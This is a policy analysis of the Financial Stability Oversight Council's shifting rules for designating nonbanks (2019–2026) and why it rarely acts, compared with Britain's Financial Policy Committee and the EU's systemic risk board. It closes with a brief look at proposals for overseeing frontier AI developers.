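The Bank's warning and the Council's September statement could both be right, since a system can be resilient today while risks build up. An outsider would need to know who holds the AI debt, how much those holders have themselves borrowed, and what they would have to sell if the debt lost value to compare the two. The Council met in private on September 29, and the Treasury's public summary has no figures on any of this.

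## Three rewrites of the designation rules, 2019 to 2026

The Council last designated a company in 2014, but its members have continued to argue about how it should designate companies. The Council replaced its 2012 guidance in December 2019 and replaced the new version in November 2023. In March 2026 it proposed restoring most of the 2019 version.

Guidance is weaker than law. The Dodd-Frank Act still sets the test for designation and requires a two-thirds vote, and the Council can depart from its guidance if it admits and explains the change. But a company can sue to hold the Council to its guidance, as MetLife did with the 2012 version, so every step the members add gives companies another possible ground for a lawsuit.

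All three votes were unanimous. RegReport's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019) covered the first, and the Treasury announced the second in *FSOC Approves Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risks*. Jerome Powell chaired the Federal Reserve throughout, and it voted to add a cost-benefit test, then to drop it, then to propose it again. Most of the other members changed with the presidency, which probably explains the unanimity.

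### What the three texts require

The March 2026 proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), restates the Council's earlier positions alongside the new ones.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do activities come first? | Yes; designation only in rare instances | No; the response depends on the risk | Yes, much as in 2019 |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Yes; benefits must justify costs | No | Yes, including costs to growth and economic security |
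| Likelihood of the firm's distress | The Council assesses it | The Council does not assess it | The Council assesses it, but need not find distress likely |
| Meaning of "threat to financial stability" | Disruption of finance that could do "severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy | Same as in 2019 |
| Chance to fix a problem before designation | The company can respond to concerns during the first stage | Much the same | The Council names possible fixes and generally expects results within 180 days |

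The activities-based approach means dealing with a risky practice wherever it occurs, through existing regulators, before singling out a company. Under the proposal, the Council's staff would watch markets for such practices and ask what could trigger the danger, how it would spread, how much of the financial system it would affect, and whether it could significantly damage the economy. If action was needed, the Council would go to the regulators, usually informally.

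The Council would turn to individual companies only if the regulators could not or did not deal with the danger. It would give a company at least 60 days' notice before voting on whether to study it in depth. During this first stage, the Council would also identify what the company or its regulators could change. If they did not solve the problem, the Council could collect confidential data from the company, propose a designation, hold a hearing if the company asked for one, and take a final vote.

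Under the proposal, a "risk" that regulators should address could do "significant" damage to the economy, but a "threat" that justifies designation must be able to do "severe" damage. The Council argues that "risk" and "threat" should have different meanings because Congress used both words in the Act. A danger could therefore be serious enough for the Council to ask regulators to act but not serious enough for it to designate anyone if they refuse.

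The cost-benefit test depends on numbers that are hard to get. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and Federal Reserve supervision would cost $2 billion a year and reduce the yearly chance of failure by a fifth. If that chance is 1%, supervision lowers it to 0.8% and saves an expected $1 billion a year, so designation fails the test. If the chance is 4%, supervision saves an expected $4 billion a year, and designation passes.

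It is hard to tell whether a large company that has never come close to failing has a 1% or a 4% chance of distress. The Council suggests models based on market prices and accounts, but market prices can stay steady while risks build up. To its credit, the proposal does not require a finding that distress is reasonably likely. The Council would also assume a weak economy and stress throughout finance, and could use ranges or explain why it cannot produce a number.

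The costs of designation are also hard to estimate, because the Federal Reserve writes a company's standards only after the Council designates it. For a nonbank whose business is much like a bank's, the Council could base its estimate on the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. The proposal has no such substitute for insurers, although three of the four companies the Council designated were insurers.

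The Council estimates in the proposal's paperwork section that companies would spend 20 hours a year supplying information, assuming one company responds. MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. The estimate looks like a placeholder, but it is also consistent with the members expecting to use the process rarely.

### The case for starting with activities

A designation applies to one company, not its competitors. If two lenders offer similar loans and only one has to meet stricter rules, borrowers may move to the other, which would shrink the designated lender without eliminating the risky loans.

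In the ten-firm example, designating one firm would not protect even that firm very well. Suppose the Federal Reserve makes it hold $6 million of equity, while the other nine keep $5 million. After a 1% fall in the price of the asset, the designated firm does not have to sell. The other nine sell $171 million, only a little less than the $190 million all ten would have sold without the designation. Their sales lower the price by another 1.71% and push the designated firm's leverage to about 29, well over the cap of 20. Requiring all ten firms to hold $6 million would have prevented the sales.

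The members made several other arguments when they approved the proposal for comment, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the first four designations had exposed the shortcomings of relying on this tool, and that clear rules would reduce uncertainty and so lower the cost of capital. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said it was extremely difficult to predict how distress at very different kinds of nonbanks would affect the system, and doubted that rules for large banks could work for nonbanks.

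Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who had helped MetLife fight its designation in 2014, called that case one of the most egregious abuses of government power he had seen in his career. He considered a cost-benefit analysis legally necessary. More usefully, he argued that to do one, the Council would have to ask whether bank-like regulation would reduce the danger it had found at a company.

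SEC chairman Paul Atkins went further than the proposal, saying that designation was never the right way to keep the financial system strong and that only Congress could fix the problem. Powell agreed that the bar for designation should be very high. The minutes do not list anyone in the seat that Congress reserved for an independent insurance expert.

William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, defended nonbank mortgage companies by saying that they were essential to the housing market and that any disruption to them could be disastrous for Americans. He meant this as a reason to leave them alone, but it is also close to the Act's test for designating a company. If a disruption would do so much harm, somebody needs to make sure these companies can survive a bad year.

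Supporters of the activities-based approach also argue that existing regulators know the companies and markets better than the Council does. That is generally true of the companies each regulator oversees. Lise Kruse, North Dakota's financial regulator and a nonvoting member of the Council, pointed out that states are the main supervisors of many nonbanks and have staff who deal with them continually.

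However, understanding individual companies is not enough to understand the system. At the same meeting, Treasury official Luke Pettit described the private credit market. The SEC oversees some of the funds that make these loans, bank regulators oversee the banks that lend to the funds, and states oversee the life insurers that invest in them. Pettit thought the banks' exposure was modest and well protected, but he said nobody knew exactly how much banks had lent to private credit firms, and that the banks' regulatory reports gave only rough estimates.

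Private credit is a good candidate for an activities-based approach because designating one fund would leave the rest of the market unchanged. Private credit also shows that the approach needs better feedback than the separate regulators now have.

### The case for keeping designation ready

The Council's 2023 members wanted to choose the tool that suited the danger, whether it came from a common practice or a single company. They did not want to designate companies first, either. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) quotes them as saying that the 2019 conditions for designation "are not legally required, are not useful or appropriate" and would hamper the Council.

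Janet Yellen, who chaired the Council as Treasury Secretary from 2021 to 2025, estimated in 2023 that a designation under the 2019 guidance could take six years. The Council's own history makes that estimate more plausible than it sounds. The most important of the SEC's 2014 rules on money market funds took effect only in October 2016, almost four years after the Council proposed its recommendation.

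If the Council had waited until then to decide whether the rules were enough, and had then spent 17 months on a company, as it did in the last stage of MetLife's review, the whole process would have taken about five years and four months. The 180 days in the 2026 proposal would bring the total to almost six years, not counting any lawsuit.

The Council could move faster by giving up on a slow regulator earlier, and the proposal does not require it to wait for a rule to take effect. It could also still use the Act's emergency procedure to shorten or skip some steps. But that procedure cannot make up for years of delay, because a company already in trouble can rarely raise much capital. In its own economic analysis, the Council lists delay and the uncertainty from changing its approach again as the proposal's two main costs.

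The second objection is that a regulator can ignore the Council's advice, whether informal or made under Section 120. Designation is the only one of these tools that is binding, and under the activities-based approach the Council can use it only after trying the others.

The proposal would also make Section 120 harder to use. Before recommending a stricter rule, the Council would have to find out whether the regulator expects to do a cost-benefit analysis of it. If not, the Council would have to do the analysis itself and could go ahead only if the results supported the recommendation.

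The activities-based approach produced very few rules after 2019. The Council made no Section 120 recommendations in the almost four years the guidance was in force. The approach's clearest result was the capital rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which followed the Council's 2020 review of the secondary mortgage market, where investors buy home loans from lenders. But those two companies dominate that market, so in practice the review was mostly about them, and they already had a federal regulator.

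The SEC issued new rules for money market funds and Treasury trading in 2023, but they followed work that the agencies did outside the Council. The record is weak evidence against the idea itself, since the Council hardly tried it. Yellen chaired the Council for nearly three of those four years and could have proposed a recommendation too.

The Council's 2023 guidance removed the earlier obstacles to designation, but the Council designated no companies in the 14 months before the administration changed. Those obstacles can therefore explain only part of its inactivity.

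The strongest reason to keep designation usable is that the prospect of it influences regulators and companies that haven't been designated. A regulator has more reason to act on a request, and a company to change, if the alternative is Federal Reserve supervision. GE Capital shrank after designation, and other companies might shrink to avoid it. The 180-day chance to fix a problem depends on this pressure, but the rest of the proposal reduces it. A company might reasonably decide to wait if it knows the Council must first try the regulators, then prove severe damage, then show that the benefits justify the costs.

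Letting companies fix problems early in the process is still a good idea. If the Council tells a company early that its short-term borrowing is the problem, the company may be able to replace that borrowing in a few months, which would make the system safer much sooner than a designation would.

### A written notice with a deadline

The newest part of the 2026 proposal is a procedure for pressing regulators to act. In some cases the Council would send an agency a written description of a potential risk and ask for a written reply by a deadline. The agency should explain in its reply what it plans to do, when, and what effect it expects. The Council could use the procedure before, after or alongside a Section 120 recommendation.

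| | Written notice (proposed) | Section 120 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | The Council's own guidance | The Dodd-Frank Act |
| Public comment | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Deadline for a reply | The Council chooses | 90 days |
| What the agency must do | The Council expects a detailed plan | Act, or explain its refusal in writing |
| Report to Congress | The proposal has no such step | Yes |

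The notice would be much faster. If the Council had followed its December 2022 warning about interest rates with a notice giving the bank regulators 60 days to submit plans, it would have had them in February 2023, a few weeks before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The plans might have been poor, and might have come too late for that bank, but the Council would have learned whether any of the regulators were acting on the risk.

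The procedure could also help when several agencies share a problem. If three regulators oversee the ten firms, each may wait for the others, because a regulator that raises equity requirements alone puts its own firms at a disadvantage. The Council could write to all three at once, compare their plans, and judge whether the combined changes were enough to stop the forced sales. No single regulator could tell this from its own plan.

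In Leveson's terms, this would improve the feedback but not close the loop. An agency's reply describes what it intends to do, but a controller also needs to know what happened afterward. An agency might promise to examine its firms' leverage and finish every examination on time while the leverage kept rising. Under the proposal, the Council would follow up to make sure regulators dealt with the danger, but the proposal does not specify what the Council would measure or how soon it would check again.

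The Council would also have no strong next step if the agency's reply was inadequate. It could make a Section 120 recommendation, which the agency could also reject, or start the long process of designating a company. It could not use designation if the danger was at a bank.

Secrecy is another weakness. The Council expects much of its early work with regulators to be nonpublic, and the proposal does not commit it to publishing its notices or the replies. Some secrecy is reasonable, because announcing that a type of fund is at risk could start a run on it. But Section 120 puts pressure on regulators mostly through the possibility of public embarrassment, which a private notice removes. The Council could publish the notices and replies after a delay, or send them confidentially to the congressional committees that oversee it, so that Congress could find out which regulators had refused to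 act.

### Growth as a condition of stability

In September 2025, Treasury staff briefed the Council on its new priorities, including why economic growth and security mattered (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2025). At their December meeting, the members heard about planned revisions to the guidance (FSOC, *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, 2025). The March 2026 proposal then added economic growth and security to the Council's method for finding risks.

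The proposal lists vulnerabilities, which are features of the financial system that can make a shock worse. Most are familiar, such as leverage, short-term funding and close connections between companies. The Council would add high asset valuations and drop "destabilizing activities" because it considers that category unclear and circular. It would also add "impediments to economic growth and economic security", where economic security includes the government's fiscal capacity, a productive economy, and access to critical resources and markets.

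As a result, the Council could treat a financial regulation as a possible threat to stability. Its members would consider whether rules impose "undue burdens" that hold back growth.

There is a sensible case for this. Borrowers repay debts out of income, so a growing economy has fewer defaults. Rules can also cause instability directly. For example, a capital rule that makes it expensive for dealers to hold Treasury securities may leave fewer buyers when everyone else wants to sell. Strict rules for banks can push lending to companies that nobody supervises closely. Bessent argued that the point of financial stability is to protect the real economy, so the Council should look at ordinary households as well as banks and markets.

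The Council has begun to do so through its Household Resilience Working Group. In March 2026 the group's staff reported on late loan payments and on fraud, which they said had affected 21% of American adults in 2024, with a median loss of about $500. Such a loss can keep a poor family from paying its bills, but it is much less clear how the harm would spread through the financial system, and the Council's small staff also has to watch everything else.

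The objection to the new approach is that it changes the controller's goal. None of the three purposes the Act gives the Council mentions growth. Growth does appear elsewhere in the law, for example where the Council must consider the long-term cost to growth of a Section 120 recommendation, but there lost growth is a cost to weigh against safety. Under the proposal, slower growth can itself count as a danger, so a member can oppose a safety rule on grounds of stability.

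If each of the ten firms has $5 million of equity and must hold $6 million for every $100 million of assets, it can own only about $83 million of assets. Unless the firms raise more equity, the new rule takes about $167 million of funding out of the market. That loss is immediate and easy to measure, while the benefit appears only when prices fall and may seem absent during a long boom. A Council that counts the lost funding as a stability risk would find it hardest to approve the rule when the firms were taking on the most debt.

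Investment in AI already presents this problem. Treasury official Christina Skinner told the members in March 2026 that this investment had added 0.3 percentage points to economic growth in 2025, and that borrowing to build data centers raised questions about leverage. The Council's Systemic Risk Committee had recommended watching for debts that might not be fully visible on balance sheets. Limiting this borrowing would reduce leverage but add to obstacles to growth. The Council lists both as vulnerabilities, and the proposal includes no rule for choosing between them.

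A Council that ignored growth would recommend some bad rules, but the cost-benefit test in the same proposal already counts effects on growth among the costs of a designation. Listing growth again as a source of instability adds little to the analysis and makes it harder for Congress to tell whether the Council is doing what the Act requires. If systemic risk rises while the economy grows quickly, the members could say they had met their goal.

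### Comments, bills and a text still in draft

The comment period ended on May 14, 2026. Public Citizen and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, two groups that favor stricter financial regulation, filed a joint objection with the Sierra Club. They argue in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous companies and would threaten the Council's own stated goals. The last point counters the growth argument, since a financial crisis can harm growth more than a stricter rule. The companies they have in mind include insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026).

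Business groups wrote to the Treasury about the nonbank guidance in July 2025, eight months before the proposal. The Joint Trades Coalition (2026), a group of trade associations, filed a comment on the final day. Lawyers who advise financial companies interpret the proposal much as its opponents do, but they are not alarmed by it. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) says the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

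Kruse had asked in March for a durable and broadly accepted process, which the Council has not yet achieved. A large insurer or lender planning ten years ahead has to expect the rules to change at least once, so it has little reason to reorganize its business around any one version.

Treasury staff presented the comments to the Council on July 15, and the members said they would keep working toward a final version, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's copy of the Treasury's summary of the next meeting, on September 29, does not mention the guidance. There was no sign of a final version by early December 2026. Until the Council adopts one, the 2023 guidance remains in place.

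Congress could settle part of the dispute by changing the Act. A House bill, H.R. 3682, would require the Council to consider other ways of dealing with a threat before it designates a company. The Senate's FSOC Improvement Act has the same aim. A future Council could not undo such a law by vote, as it can undo guidance, and a company could sue if the Council skipped this step.

A law of this kind would be easier to defend if it also strengthened the alternatives. For example, Congress could give regulators a deadline to answer the Council's written notices, and let the Council proceed to designation if the deadline passed without adequate action. Otherwise the law would make the activities-based approach permanent without requiring anyone to follow the Council's advice. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless they become law.

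## Why the Council acts so rarely, and how Britain and the EU chose differently

The Council has designated no company since 2014, under three sets of guidance that differed greatly in strictness, so the guidance can't be the main reason for its inactivity. Officials and scholars have suggested several other reasons, each of which would need a different remedy. Britain and the EU set up bodies for the same job at about the same time, but gave them different powers and leadership, so comparing them with the Council offers a rough test of these explanations.

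### Nothing left to designate, or no wish to

The Congressional Research Service suggests three explanations for why the list of designated nonbanks has been empty since 2018. The most comforting is that no nonbank is now so large and connected that its failure would threaten the financial system. Treasury Secretary Mnuchin took roughly this view in 2019. If he was right, we would expect the largest nonbanks to have become smaller or simpler, and the Council to have examined them and found them safe. But the largest have generally grown since 2018, and there is no public record of such a review.

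A bigger company can still be safer. The Council has also kept the names of companies under review confidential, so it may have reviewed some and stopped without announcing it. But because outsiders can't tell whether the Council checked, an empty list of designated companies is poor evidence of safety.

A second possible explanation is that the members don't believe designation reduces risk. Several members said something close to this in March 2026. But if they distrusted only designation, they would presumably have used the Council's other tools more, and they hardly have. The members who rewrote the guidance in 2023 also defended designation and then didn't use it.

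Amias Gerety, the Council's first staff member, told a House subcommittee that the conditions added in 2019 had made designation "unworkable" (Gerety, 2024, *Testimony of Amias Gerety*). He worked at the Treasury from 2009 to 2017 and now invests in financial start-ups. Even under the original guidance, he said, each designation took a year and a half to two years, and the Federal Reserve proposed tailored standards more than two years after that. Companies can grow faster than this process moves. Lehman Brothers had $202 billion in assets six years before it failed, and by the spring of 2008 it was describing a balance sheet regularly above $1 trillion.

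Gerety makes a good case that designation is slow, but that is a reason to start early and doesn't explain why the Council never started. He testified two months after the Council had dropped the conditions he objected to, and no designation followed.

### The cost of acting, and whose territory it is

The Service has the most evidence for its third reading, that designation became politically impossible to sustain. With only four companies on the list, each could credibly complain that it would face rules its competitors escaped. Three of the four were insurers, although investment banks had been central to the crisis. The insurance industry could therefore describe designation as an indirect way to impose federal regulation on a business that Congress had left to the states.

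On this reading, designation should last where it costs companies little, as it has for the eight financial market utilities.

The Service extends the argument beyond designation to new rules, which impose costs on an industry now to prevent a harm that is still abstract. That could also explain why the Council never finished its one Section 120 recommendation. But some of its member agencies adopted costly rules in the same years, such as the SEC's rules for money market funds and Treasury trading. Regulators can apparently accept the political consequences when the rule is their own.

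Perhaps the agency heads are protecting their authority over the companies they regulate. The pattern of designations somewhat supports this idea. The Council designated more companies in insurance than in any other industry, and no voting agency regulates insurance. The SEC, which has a vote and regulates asset managers, reportedly helped that industry stop the Council from pursuing them. An agency head who supports action against another agency's companies can also expect that agency to support action against their own.

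The evidence against this is that there has been little open conflict. The Service describes a collegial body that works by consensus, with no notable open resistance to the Treasury Secretary and no public disputes over jurisdiction. In 2012 the SEC's chairman asked the Council for help against her own commission instead of guarding its territory.

Silence is weak evidence, though, because members who expect a colleague to object may never raise the subject. The Service warns that consensus can lead to inertia and limit decisions to what the most reluctant member will accept. Since 2020, some agencies have formed small groups outside the Council, which suggests that agencies will cooperate as long as each one writes its own rules and the other members are not involved.

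### A chair who changes with the president

The Treasury Secretary sets the Council's agenda, and the Council's attention to climate change has varied with who holds that office. Mnuchin reportedly testified in 2019 that he did not consider climate change part of the Council's job. Under his successor, Janet Yellen, the Council published a report on climate-related financial risk in 2021 and set up two committees on the subject. In September 2025, under Scott Bessent, it disbanded both. Cybersecurity, which divides the parties much less, stayed on the agenda throughout.

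Paolo Saguato, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2022) that such swings come from the Council's design. He calls this the "hostage" problem. Congress assumed that a committed Treasury Secretary would always be in charge, but the Secretary answers to the President and can speed the Council up or slow it down. In his account, the Council's activity rose under Obama, fell under Trump, and was beginning to rise again under Biden.

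He finds a second flaw. Congress wanted the Federal Reserve to be what he calls a regulator of last resort, ready to supervise dangerous companies that no other agency could handle. But the Federal Reserve has to wait for the Council to designate a nonbank, so a strong agency's authority depends on a weak one. Without designation, he writes, the Council resembles the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which President Reagan created in 1988 to bring together the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

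Saguato wrote early in Yellen's term, and the rest of her term was a fair test of his theory. The Council grew and loosened its guidance, but it took none of the formal action we would expect under a sympathetic chair if the chair were the main obstacle. The chair's politics explain what the Council studies and how many people it employs better than why it takes so little formal action.

Saguato proposes two reforms. The more modest would make the chair of the Federal Reserve a co-chair of the Council. Either co-chair could call a meeting, and a designation would need the support of only one of them, along with the other votes required. All the commissioners of agencies such as the SEC would become members, but each agency would have a single vote, decided by a majority of its commissioners.

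Co-chairs would end the Treasury Secretary's veto, but that helps only if the Federal Reserve wants to go further than the Treasury. There is little sign that it has wanted to, since Jerome Powell voted for every rewrite of the guidance. The change in voting would make members represent their agencies better, but it might have silenced the SEC's chairman in 2012, when three of her four colleagues opposed her.

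The bolder option is to replace the Council with a Systemic Risk Board inside the Federal Reserve. The board would choose a lead regulator for each dangerous company or activity, and the Federal Reserve would step in if that regulator did nothing. This would add the missing step to the control loop, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power in one agency, which Congress refused to do after the crisis. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the government's response, later wrote in a passage Saguato quotes that Congress "had no interest in giving it sweeping power".

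A 2020 House bill, the Systemic Risk Mitigation Act, would have given the backup power to the Council itself. As Saguato describes it, the Council would recommend a rule on a dangerous activity and give the regulator 12 months to adopt one. If the regulator adopted no rule or an inadequate one, the Council could write its own. With ten firms split among three regulators, one reluctant regulator could no longer leave its firms with too little equity. The bill never became law, and the power would still have depended on the Council being willing to vote to use it.

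Two explanations best fit the Council's record since 2014. Its members are reluctant to interfere with one another's agencies, and acting is politically damaging. Both problems continued under chairs from both parties and would remain if Congress changed only the chair.

### Britain's committee inside the central bank

Britain gave the job to its central bank, the Bank of England. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee became a statutory body in April 2013, after an interim committee had worked on the same problems in 2011 and 2012. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024) describe its first decade in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. They write for the Bank, so their article is a good guide to the committee's powers but is less impartial about its achievements.

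The Governor of the Bank chairs the committee, which has 12 voting members: the Governor, five other Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and five outside experts whom the finance minister appoints. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, sends a representative who can't vote.

The committee acts mainly through two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. The FCA, which is separate from the Bank, oversees markets and how financial firms treat their customers, and supervises the soundness of many smaller firms.

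The committee can send either regulator a recommendation on any part of its work. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practical or explain why it won't. Bennett and colleagues count 24 recommendations between 2013 and September 2024, including some to other bodies, which have no legal duty to reply.

The committee can also issue an order, called a direction. Parliament later added this power to the Bank of England Act 1998, under the heading *Directions by Financial Policy Committee*. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable and report on how it is doing so, whereas the American Council's proposed written notice could only ask for a plan.

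The power has limits. Under *Directions by Financial Policy Committee*, a direction must cover a class of firms rather than a single company. It can't set a deadline or require a regulator to do something outside the regulator's own powers. HM Treasury specifies which tools the committee may use, and both houses of Parliament must normally approve them. In an emergency the Treasury can act first, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it.

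So far Parliament has given the committee tools for three purposes: setting minimum equity for banks and large investment firms relative to their assets, raising capital requirements for lending to particular sectors, and limiting mortgages relative to the value of the home or the borrower's income. By September 2024 the committee had not used the tools for sectoral lending or mortgages.

If the ten firms were all banks, the committee could solve the problem by ordering the PRA to require each of them to hold $6 million of equity for every $100 million of assets. It would not need to show that any one of them was dangerous. If they were hedge funds, the committee could only make a recommendation.

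The committee must also set the countercyclical capital buffer every quarter. This is an extra layer of capital that banks build up when risks are growing and can use when they take losses. The committee considers a rate of about 2% normal. When the pandemic began, it immediately cut the rate to zero so that banks could absorb losses without reducing lending.

### The limit on large mortgages

The committee's best-documented intervention began in June 2014, when it recommended that both regulators limit loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more to 15% of each lender's new mortgages. Both adopted the limit. Heavily indebted households cut their spending sharply in bad times, which can deepen a recession. The lender may be safe even when this happens, so a supervisor who looks only at the lender could miss the risk.

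In July 2025 the committee changed the limit to apply to the market as a whole. The Bank of England's *High loan to income lending* (2026) explains that some lenders made few loans at high multiples of income while others wanted to make more, and that most lenders stayed well below the limit to avoid breaching it by accident. If two lenders of equal size make 25% and 5% of their loans at high multiples, the market is at 15%. The first lender would have been over the limit under the old rule, but the new rule lets it use the share that the second lender doesn't.

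Lenders were well below the limit. According to the Bank of England (2026), the lenders subject to it issue about 850,000 mortgages a year, of which an average of 76,000, or about 9%, are at high multiples of income. The 15% limit would allow 127,500.

The regulators also proposed that, if the market as a whole went over the limit, every lender above 15% would reduce its excess by the same fraction each quarter. If the fraction were a fifth, a lender at 25% would fall to 23% after one quarter, 21.4% after two, and about 19% after a year. Lenders below 15% could not go above it in the meantime. The FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026) confirms that both regulators have now put the market-wide approach into effect and will calculate the total every quarter.

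In Leveson's terms, this is close to a complete control loop. The committee has a numerical limit, regular feedback, and regulators who can correct the process. The loop's weak point is delay. Several lenders may see room under the limit and expand in the same quarter, pushing the market over it before the figures appear. Mortgages also take a long time to go from offer to completion, and lenders would not have to withdraw offers already made. A gradual correction may be too slow in a housing boom.

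### Where the British committee is weak

The committee's powers are strongest over banks. In September 2022 the market for British government bonds stopped working properly, in trouble involving funds that pension schemes use to match their investments to future pensions. The committee recommended that the Bank act to calm the market, and later that the pensions regulator make sure the funds could survive a larger rise in interest rates. The regulator had no duty to comply or explain, and in March 2023 the committee had to recommend that the regulator's responsibilities include financial stability. The committee was addressing a gap that a crisis had exposed, though by June 2024 the funds had made enough progress for it to close two of its recommendations.

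Critics also question the committee's independence, because Bank officials hold half the votes and some of the same people sit on the committee that runs the PRA. Up to September 2024, the members had always agreed without a vote. That may reflect careful discussion, but it may also mean that people who work together notice and miss the same risks.

The government also presses the committee to support growth. In July, Norman (2026) reported in *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning* that the Bank planned a "broad reform" of capital rules while warning of growing economic risks. In October, HM Treasury asked for the capital reforms "as quickly as possible" in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026). It also told the committee to aim for better access to home ownership, including through the limit on large mortgages, without endangering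 stability.

None of this proves that the committee gave in to the government, because the law already makes growth a secondary objective and some capital rules may overlap, as the committee concluded. But the committee and the government now want similar changes, so it is hard to tell how the committee would behave if they disagreed.

### The EU's board of 65

The EU had a harder problem, because its financial system spans many countries, each with its own regulators. In 2010 it created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch the whole system, including banks, insurers, investment funds and clearinghouses. According to Saguato, the European Central Bank provides the Board's offices and staff, and the bank's president chairs the Board. The two are legally separate because some EU members don't use the euro.

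The Board's 2011 annual report listed 65 members, of whom 37 could vote. Most of the voters headed national central banks. The chairs of the three EU-wide financial regulators and a member of the European Commission could also vote. National supervisors attended but could not vote.

The Board can warn of a danger, or recommend a remedy to a regulator, a national government or the Commission, but it can't give orders or designate a company. The recipient of a recommendation must act or explain why it hasn't. If it does neither, the Board can take the matter to other EU institutions or, with a two-thirds vote, publish the recommendation.

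In its first decade the Board made recommendations on subjects including money market funds, bank funding, and leverage in investment funds. Money market funds are the closest match to the American case, since the Council's only Section 120 proposal also concerned them. But Saguato doesn't report how the recipients responded, so we can't tell from his account whether "act or explain" changed anything. The obvious criticism is that nobody can enforce the Board's advice. He also concedes that 65 members can be hard to manage, though he thinks the size brings in more information and a wider range of views.

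| | American Council | British committee | EU board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Treasury Secretary | Governor of the Bank of England | President of the European Central Bank |
| Voting members | 10 | 12 | 37 in 2011 |
| Can it order a regulator to make a rule? | Only on clearing and payment systems | Yes, with tools Parliament has approved | No |
| Must a regulator answer a recommendation? | Yes, if it is a final one under Section 120 | Yes | Yes |
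| Can it single out a company? | Yes, a nonbank or a financial market utility | No | No |
| Recommendations | One proposal under Section 120, never made final | 24 from 2013 to September 2024 | Several in its first decade |

### Orders, replies and votes

The British committee's power to give orders may matter even when it goes unused, because a regulator has less reason to refuse a recommendation if an order could follow. But the PRA is part of the Bank, and the head of the FCA votes on the committee, so both might have adopted the mortgage limit anyway. The record doesn't show how much the threat of an order influenced them and how much their overlap with the committee did.

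A duty to reply is not enough, since American regulators already have one under Section 120 but the Council has never made a final recommendation for them to answer. The British committee made about two recommendations a year. The difference may come partly from the committee's routine. It must set the capital buffer every quarter, so even leaving the buffer unchanged is a decision it has to defend in public. The Council must also meet every quarter, but it can listen to presentations and decide nothing. Congress could require regular decisions from the Council without giving it any power over regulators, for instance by making it vote each quarter on whether a named danger needs action and publish its reasons.

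Forcing members to take a position can change how they work. Gerety recalls that the signed statements Congress requires with each annual report did more than the staff's analysis to make members engage with the report. The statements were identical in 2025, which suggests that the effect has worn off. It would be harder for members to give a routine answer if they had to vote on a specific danger.

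The EU board is larger than the Council and has weaker powers, yet it has made formal recommendations. Size and a lack of binding power therefore can't fully explain why the Council so rarely acts. Who votes may matter more. On the Council, eight of the ten votes belong to the heads of agencies that might have to carry out a recommendation or defend their own rules against one. In the EU, national supervisors attend without a vote, although some of the central banks that do vote also supervise banks. In Britain, most votes belong to the central bank and outside experts. This comparison supports the view that the Council acts rarely partly because its members protect their own agencies' territory, though three bodies are too few to prove it.

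### The case for elected control

The democratic argument for having a cabinet officer chair the Council is stronger than the Council's record suggests. No formula can determine how much risk a country should accept. If a British household earns £40,000 and wants to borrow £200,000, its mortgage is five times its income and counts toward the 15% limit on high loan-to-income lending. The limit may prevent a worse recession, but it may also keep a family that could have repaid the loan from buying a home. Voters can reasonably expect someone they elected to answer for that choice. They also pay if it goes wrong, because governments end up guaranteeing funds and rescuing companies.

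Saguato accepts much of this. He says elections should affect financial policy, and that a Council that slows down under a new president could be seen as accountable to voters. Independent experts also make mistakes, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank. If a central bank misjudges a danger, it may be years before anyone can replace its leaders.

The benefit of a stricter rule may not come until after the next election or the one after that. Gerety adds that long periods of stability make people more willing to take risks as memories of the last crisis fade. Elected officials therefore have the least reason to act when debt is building up fastest.

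An elected government can set the goals without controlling each decision. In Britain, Parliament approves the tools in advance, and HM Treasury makes its recommendations in a public letter every year. The committee must give reasons if it rejects them, but no minister votes on its decisions. The letter of October 2026 may be unwelcome pressure, but anyone can read it. The American Treasury Secretary can single-handedly block a designation, or keep a subject off the agenda unless a majority of the members insist. It seems better for the government to make its political choices publicly and let the members vote on how to apply them.

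Congress could not simply copy the British committee. Two regulators cover about 99% of new British mortgages, apart from a small exemption. A similar mortgage limit in the United States would need action by several federal agencies and the states. More American lending also passes through markets and funds, where the British committee has to rely on recommendations, as the Council does.

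## Proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers, 2025 to 2026

When Congress created the Council, the financial industry already had almost a dozen federal regulators, whereas frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no federal regulator of their own. Since 2025, three US states have passed laws covering them, the White House has issued an executive order, and the heads of the leading companies have published rival plans for a national oversight body.

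Nearly all of these measures deal with one developer at a time, much as bank examiners dealt with banks before 2008. Cross-developer AI risk arises from several developers together, for instance because their models share a weakness, they depend on the same suppliers, or they are racing. Suppose three developers each plan two months of tests for a new model. One cuts its tests to a month so that it can release first, and the others do the same to keep their customers. Each company can still show an examiner a completed set of tests, and an examiner who sees only that company's files might not find out why all three models were released a month early.

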